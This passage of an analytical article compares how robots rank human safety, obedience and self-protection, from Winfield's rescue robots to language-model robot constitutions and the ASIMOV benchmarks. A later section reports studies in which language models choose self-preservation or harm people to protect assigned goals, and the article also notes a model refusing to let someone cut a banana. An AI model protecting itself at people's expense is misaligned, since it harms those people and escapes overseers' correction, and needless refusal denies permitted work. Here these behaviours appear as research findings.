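| The same, but with an order to go to the other table | Blocked the way, then obeyed |

In the second situation, obedience conflicts with self-preservation. In the third, human safety conflicts with self-preservation, and in the fourth, it conflicts with obedience. The paper plots five trials of each situation, and the rescuer behaved in line with Asimov's ranking.

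These trials show that the whole loop of tracking, simulation and override can work on physical machines, but not that it works reliably. Five successes in five trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The rescuer also knew in advance which table was dangerous, and the "person" walked slowly in a straight line and stopped whenever the rescuer came within half a metre. A patient might step around the robot or trip over it. In his 2025 talk, Winfield said there were still no ethical robots in the real world and probably wouldn't be for some years.

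### A rank order or a sum?

The program first turns distance from danger into a safety score,

1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))),

where d is the predicted final distance in metres. The score is 0.08 at the dangerous spot, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at half a metre. A person counts as safe above 0.75, which means more than about 36 cm away.

In an earlier version of the paper, *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), the program adds the person's score to the robot's if the person is safe and has given no order. Otherwise it uses the person's score alone. Without an order, every option that leaves the person safe therefore scores above 0.75, and no option that leaves the person in danger does. This is a threshold on human safety with a plain sum above it. Once the person is more than 36 cm from the danger, the robot can trade some of the person's remaining safety for its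 own.

In this version, an order removes the robot's own safety from the calculation, and obedience itself is not scored. The robot carries out the order unless the program overrides it for the person's safety. The program does so only if the best and worst options differ by more than 0.2, so it also allows small losses in the person's safety.

The 2017 version does score obedience. If the person is safe, the program combines the robot's own safety with a bonus for following an order or a penalty for ignoring one. If the person is in danger, it uses only the person's safety score. The scores for the two cases now overlap, so leaving the person in danger can score higher than keeping them safe. Suppose there is no order, and the person will stop 25 cm from the danger unless the robot blocks the way by standing on the dangerous spot. Doing nothing scores 0.5 and the rescue scores at most 0.08,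 so the robot would protect itself and leave the person in danger.

The four experiments didn't include a case like this, so they couldn't reveal the problem. The formula switches between two scores at a threshold, so it is neither a strict rank order nor an ordinary weighted sum. The designer could make it a rank order by filtering the options one goal at a time, as Dennis and colleagues did in their simulation.

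### Two in danger again

*Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes a repeat of the dilemma with NAO robots. The rescuer ran the same code and started midway between two dangerous places, with a stand-in heading for each. In three of five trials it set off towards one and then switched to the other. Winfield calls it "pathologically indecisive". The wavering therefore wasn't limited to the small wheeled robots, though the same laboratory ran both tests with largely the same method.

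The 2017 paper includes a margin meant to prevent needless switching. The program enforces the best option only if it beats the next best by at least 0.2. But this rule compares the options with each other, not with what the robot is already doing. When two rescues are equally good, neither leads by 0.2, so the program would enforce neither. The 2016 rule compares the best option with the worst, so the program could enforce whichever rescue looked slightly better at that moment. A margin in favour of the current rescue would be a better way to prevent needless switching.

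In some of the later experiments, the rescuer could also call out "danger!" If the other robot answered that it had understood, the rescuer treated it as responsible for itself and didn't intervene. A care robot that could warn one patient while moving towards the other might protect both, as long as the first patient heard the warning and was able to stop.

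## Written rank orders for robots run by language models

The rescue robots compared scores a program had calculated for each move. A robot run by a language model, a program that continues whatever text it receives, can take its priorities in English instead. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that roboticists said in 2009 they couldn't build Asimov's laws into robots because the laws were in English. Now an engineer can paste the laws into the model's instructions. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory behind that paper, calls such a list of rules a robot constitution. The list can put human safety first, but no part of the program has to compare the robot's options in that order.

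### Where the rules enter

An early constitution, from January 2024, governed a fleet of office robots, each with a wheeled base and one arm. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, describe how 53 of these robots recorded about 77,000 attempts at tasks over seven months in four buildings. A language model chose the tasks, and the rules and limits applied at three points:

1. **Proposal.** A second model, which can interpret images, describes what the robot sees. The language model receives this description together with the constitution and proposes tasks.
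2. **Critique.** Another prompt repeats the constitution and asks the language model either to assign each task to a method of control or to reject it with a reason. The program then picks one of the accepted tasks at random.
3. **Physical limits.** The robot stops if the force on its joints exceeds a threshold, and anyone can press an emergency stop button. Staff remove dangerous objects beforehand and keep the robots in sight unless the area is barricaded.

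Only the physical limits work regardless of what the language model writes. Ahn and colleagues added them because even a good prompt does not guarantee that such a model will be safe.

The constitution has general rules adapted from Asimov, safety rules (no tasks involving people or animals, no sharp or electrical objects), and rules about the robot's body (nothing heavier than a book, nothing that needs two arms). The last rule requires the robot to follow any human command it receives. The program picks at random among the accepted tasks, so it doesn't compare how safe they are. The order of the rules matters only when they conflict, for example when someone tells the robot to do something that would damage it.

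### Self-protection above obedience

AutoRT's constitution ranks not injuring people first, protecting the robot second and obeying orders third, which reverses Asimov's second and third laws. The robot should therefore refuse an order that would damage it. Ahn and colleagues explain that people's requests were more likely to endanger the robots than the robots were to endanger people. This ranking is sensible for a robot collecting practice data, because a broken arm is a much greater loss than a refused task.

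A hospital that copied the order might get a robot that hardly works. Suppose the care robot has to choose one of its four policies and treats any harm up to 0.005 as safe enough, which rules out only C (pass fast). The rest of the order then decides:

| What comes after human safety | Choice | Delivery | Robot loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, then robot loss | B: pass slowly | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Lowest robot loss, then task | D: stay on the charger | 0.10 | 0 |
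| Robot loss of at most 0.02, then task | D: stay on the charger | 0.10 | 0 |
| Robot loss of at most 0.05, then task | B: pass slowly | 0.95 | 0.03 |

Over 1,000 trips, choosing D instead of B saves 30 robots and prevents one injury, but 850 patients don't get their medicine. Any loss threshold of 0.03 or more avoids this. The written rule that a robot "must protect its own existence" contains no threshold. It fits the second and fourth rows of the table equally well, and the language model may interpret it differently at different times.

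Ahn and colleagues also removed the part of Asimov's first law about harm through inaction. Their robots could do little to prevent harm, and the researchers say they didn't want to bias the robots towards inaction. In a hospital, removing that part could itself bias a robot towards inaction, as it can under a strict order. Suppose one missed delivery in 100 injures a patient. If those injuries count, D's harm rises from 0.001 to 0.010, above the threshold. Of the remaining policies, B loses the fewest robots, so the robot goes back to work even with self-protection ranked second.

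### What the rules changed

To test the constitution, Ahn and colleagues set up five scenes containing things the robots should leave alone, such as sharp objects, lifelike toy animals and people. They then removed the rules from the proposal prompt, the critique prompt or both. In one version, the proposal prompt even asked for dangerous tasks. The table gives the share of the remaining tasks that were safe and feasible:

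| Critique | Proposals: asked for dangerous tasks | Proposals: no rules | Proposals: with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 49 (27%) | 9 of 50 (18%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Without rules | 11 of 43 (26%) | 5 of 34 (15%) | 26 of 39 (67%) |
| With rules | 13 of 15 (87%) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

The written rules made a much larger difference than asking the model to check its own proposals without any rules, which had almost no effect. Even with the rules in both prompts, one accepted task in six was unsuitable. In ordinary use, the critique rejected only 17 of 31 unsuitable tasks, along with 28 acceptable ones. The people controlling the robots remotely refused the other 14 unsuitable tasks.

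This test removed all the rules together, so it can't show whether the robots followed the rules' ranking. The plain prohibitions on sharp objects and living things probably accounted for most of the effect in these scenes. To test the ranking, a researcher could keep the same rules, swap the second and third, and tell the robot to do something that might damage it.

### A benchmark made from accidents

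Sermanet and colleagues wanted rules that were more detailed than Asimov's and based on situations robots might meet. They gave a model pictures from robots' cameras and asked it to imagine a dangerous change, such as a small child standing beside the robot. An image generator added the change, and the model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones.

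The same process produced the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable. Besides the pictures, it draws on injury reports from American hospitals and on dilemmas, some of them from science fiction. People judged 1,140 of the 2,273 instructions in the evaluation set, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match those judgements.

A program turns thousands of rules into a constitution by adding one rule at a time and skipping any that repeat or conflict with earlier ones. Another program searches for a situation in which a rule fails and amends the rule to cover it. For example, Asimov's first law could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because cutting into a patient injures them. The amended law lets the robot minimise harm instead, which is closer to a strict ranking than to a ban on every injury.

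The researchers compared 339 constitutions using Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have long since surpassed. They also ran an adversarial version in which they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution.

| Constitution | Ordinary prompt | Adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% |
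| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Sermanet and colleagues highlight the average of the two columns, which rises from 58.6% without a constitution to 84.3% with the best one. Most of that gain comes from the adversarial prompt. In that test, they asked the model with a constitution whether an instruction violated the rules, but asked the model without one whether the instruction was undesirable, which is the judgement the prompt had reversed. They acknowledge that this puts the model without a constitution at a disadvantage.

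With the ordinary prompt, the best constitution adds about four points. Some of that gain may be luck, because it was chosen as the highest scorer of 339 on the same questions. It is also about 298,000 characters long, the length of a short novel, so it would slow the robot down and few people would check it. Amending can also lower scores, as it did for Asimov's laws.

The results also depend on the model. On the questions about injuries, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. This part of the benchmark has only 163 human judgements, so each change amounts to two to four answers.

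Most questions in the benchmark concern a single instruction. They test whether a model recognises something undesirable, which a robot has to do before it can rank anything. A model could answer all of them correctly and still put a delivery ahead of a patient when it has to choose between the two.

### Newer models, simpler rules

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, September 2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark and tested newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. These three identified the most likely injury in a written scene 92.3% of the time on average. Judging how an action would affect the danger was harder, and the top models got 74% right.

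Another part of the benchmark tests written rules directly. The prompt gives the robot's limits, for example that it can lift 10 kg with one arm, 20 kg with both and nothing heavier. The model then sees a picture and has to point to the objects it may handle. Each of the 164 pictures contains at least one object that breaks the rule, and pointing to any such object counts as a violation. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75% across the models tested. These rules have no exceptions and don't conflict with one another, so a model following a constitution that requires it to weigh rules against each other has to do more than this test required.

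More computation before answering helped, especially for small models. Jindal and colleagues also trained a robotics model on 200 examples with worked reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with a penalty for pointing at forbidden objects. The resulting model had the lowest violation rate of all the models they compared. Because the penalty is one term in the reward, this method also relies on a weighted sum.

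Google DeepMind then released Gemini Robotics ER 2 in July 2026, which plans a robot's actions and leaves control of its movements to another model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it follows safety instructions and detects people better than its predecessor and other leading models. The model stopped a humanoid robot when someone came near and resumed work once the area was clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe commands, can tell if a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

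All these results come from Google DeepMind, which makes the model. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids using the model for safety-critical work and gives healthcare as an example, so a hospital could not use it to run the care robot.

Timing also needs testing on physical machines. In the 2025 benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment when someone could have prevented an accident was accurate to within half a second in 56% of the videos. A robot moving at 1 m per second covers half a metre in that time. The survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that benchmarks for timely safety responses use simulations or videos and don't measure the whole process on a robot.

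### The model's survival against other people's safety

A constitution that ranks people above the robot matters most when the robot's own operation is at stake. Researchers have tested language models on written versions of such situations, but the wording can affect the results.

*Survive at All Costs* (2026) gives a model a role, a scenario and two options, and tells it this is a simulation. The model must choose twice, once with "superficial" thoughts for users to see and once with "true inner thoughts" that nobody will ever know. A response counts as self-preserving if either choice protects the model's existence or operation.

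This prompt may produce some of the behaviour it is meant to detect. Asking for secret thoughts that differ from public ones suggests a character with something to hide, and training text contains many stories about machines that fight for survival. The model may be continuing such a story, and there is no sign that it would act the same way when controlling a robot. The test also records more self-preservation because it counts a response if either of the two answers is self-preserving. If a model picked the self-preserving option 20% of the time in each answer, independently, the test would record it in 36% of responses.

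The scoring rule counts self-preserving choices whether or not they hurt anyone. It would therefore count a care robot's return to its charger in an empty corridor, which is ordinary upkeep. A test of whether a robot ranks human safety above its own upkeep has to measure how often the robot protects itself in ways that hurt people.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) has a more informative design because it varies both the importance of the goal and the severity of the harm. Some of its twelve goals concern the model's own operation, and these range from avoiding ten minutes offline to avoiding permanent replacement. Others have nothing to do with survival, such as finishing a weekly report on time. The harms fall into six categories, and one of the worst harms is impersonating a safety official and sending people into an unsafe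 building.

Under a strict order, a model would refuse to cause the harm whether it stood to lose ten minutes or its existence. If a model caused harm more often as the stakes rose, it would be trading safety against those stakes, and researchers could estimate the exchange rate much as they would estimate the care robot's weight w. Comparing the goals also helps to separate self-preservation from obedience. A model that does as much harm for a weekly report as to avoid replacement is probably pursuing whatever goal the prompt assigns.

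Another reason for caution is that seemingly minor changes in a prompt's wording may affect a model's judgments. Sermanet and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, without a constitution, to check commands in seven driving situations. It judged five correctly, six when asked to reason first, and all seven when also reminded that the scene was real. Seven cases are very few, but the model and the commands were the same each time.

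Running a model on a physical robot makes the situation less like a story. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), language models control a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a camera and distance sensors. At each step the model observes the surroundings, reasons and picks an action. It can check the battery and send the robot to its dock, so the model decides when to recharge.

The same equipment could test whether a robot follows a rank order. A researcher might have the robot deliver something past a dummy patient, with the battery at 80% on half the runs and at 5% on the rest, and count how often it comes too close. If the robot kept a safe distance at 80% but came too close at 5%, it would be trading the patient's safety for its own charge, regardless of the constitution in its prompt. Using a dummy would also let researchers measure the rate without putting real patients at risk.

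### Why a written order is not an optimiser

Constrained and lexicographic methods compare estimated values, either with a limit or with each other. A language model with a constitution in its prompt instead produces each word according to probabilities that depend on all the text before it. A rule against injuring people makes some continuations less likely, but so does every other sentence in the prompt, including a nurse's request to hurry.

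Suppose the care robot's constitution puts patients first, and the model normally passes people slowly on 98% of trips and fast on 2%. Its harm is about 0.0024, within a limit of 0.005. During a busy shift, staff mark most deliveries as urgent, and the share of fast trips rises to 30%. Harm rises to 0.0074, above the limit, although the constitution hasn't changed. The program never compared the robot's harm with the limit.

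A robot trained by constrained or lexicographic learning can also fail if its neural network estimates harm badly. But its designers have defined what the network should estimate, so they can compare its estimates with the injuries that occur and correct them. Designers who use a constitution can also count injuries, but they don't know which estimate, if any, was wrong. The model may have overlooked the patient, misjudged the risk, or given more weight to the word "urgent" than to the first rule.

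A few lines of ordinary code can enforce numerical rules more reliably than a language model. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for language models that direct humanoid robots, gives two examples: stop when a person is within half a metre, and stop when the battery falls below 15%. A simple monitor can enforce both, but the benchmark tests models on such rules because a model that can't keep to a stated distance can't be trusted with vaguer goals. If the battery rule sent the robot to its charger instead of stopping it, the two rules could conflict when a patient stood in the way. Code that checks the distance first, and the battery only if the way is clear, would put the patient first whenever the sensors were right.

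### Harms that nobody has written as a cost

The best argument for written constitutions is that most harms have no sensor and no cost function. Sermanet and colleagues give the examples of a soft toy on a hot stove and peanuts served to someone with an allergy. In a hospital, a robot might hand medicine to the wrong patient or park in front of a fire exit. A designer can't list every case, but a language model may recognise many from one sentence about avoiding harm. Staff can also read the rules, object to them and change them, which they can't do with the parameters of a network.

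A model that recognises more harms can also refuse harmless instructions. In a live demonstration, a model checking instructions against a constitution refused to let someone cut a banana because one rule protected fragile objects. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that interpreting rules requires common sense, so the designer still depends on the model's judgement.

A robot could combine the approaches by using the model to recognise harms and other software to enforce the order. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that would check every command before it reached the robot's body, though they haven't built it. In the demonstration, the model gave each instruction a violation score based on its confidence that the instruction broke a rule. The score was 0% for cutting a banana and 92% for using the knife on a hand.

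Ranking options by such scores could put a minor injury ahead of a serious one, because the scores measure a model's confidence and not the danger. A model might report 95% confidence that bumping a patient's foot breaks a rule and only 40% confidence that the robot's tray holds the wrong medicine. A program that ranked by score would protect the foot first. To rank by danger, it would need the chance and severity of each injury, and a language model's estimates of those would need checking against real outcomes.

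Fixed rules aren't enough either. A care robot that always stops half a metre from people can never hand over medicine. Someone or something has to judge whether a person is the patient waiting for the medicine and whether the robot can safely come closer.
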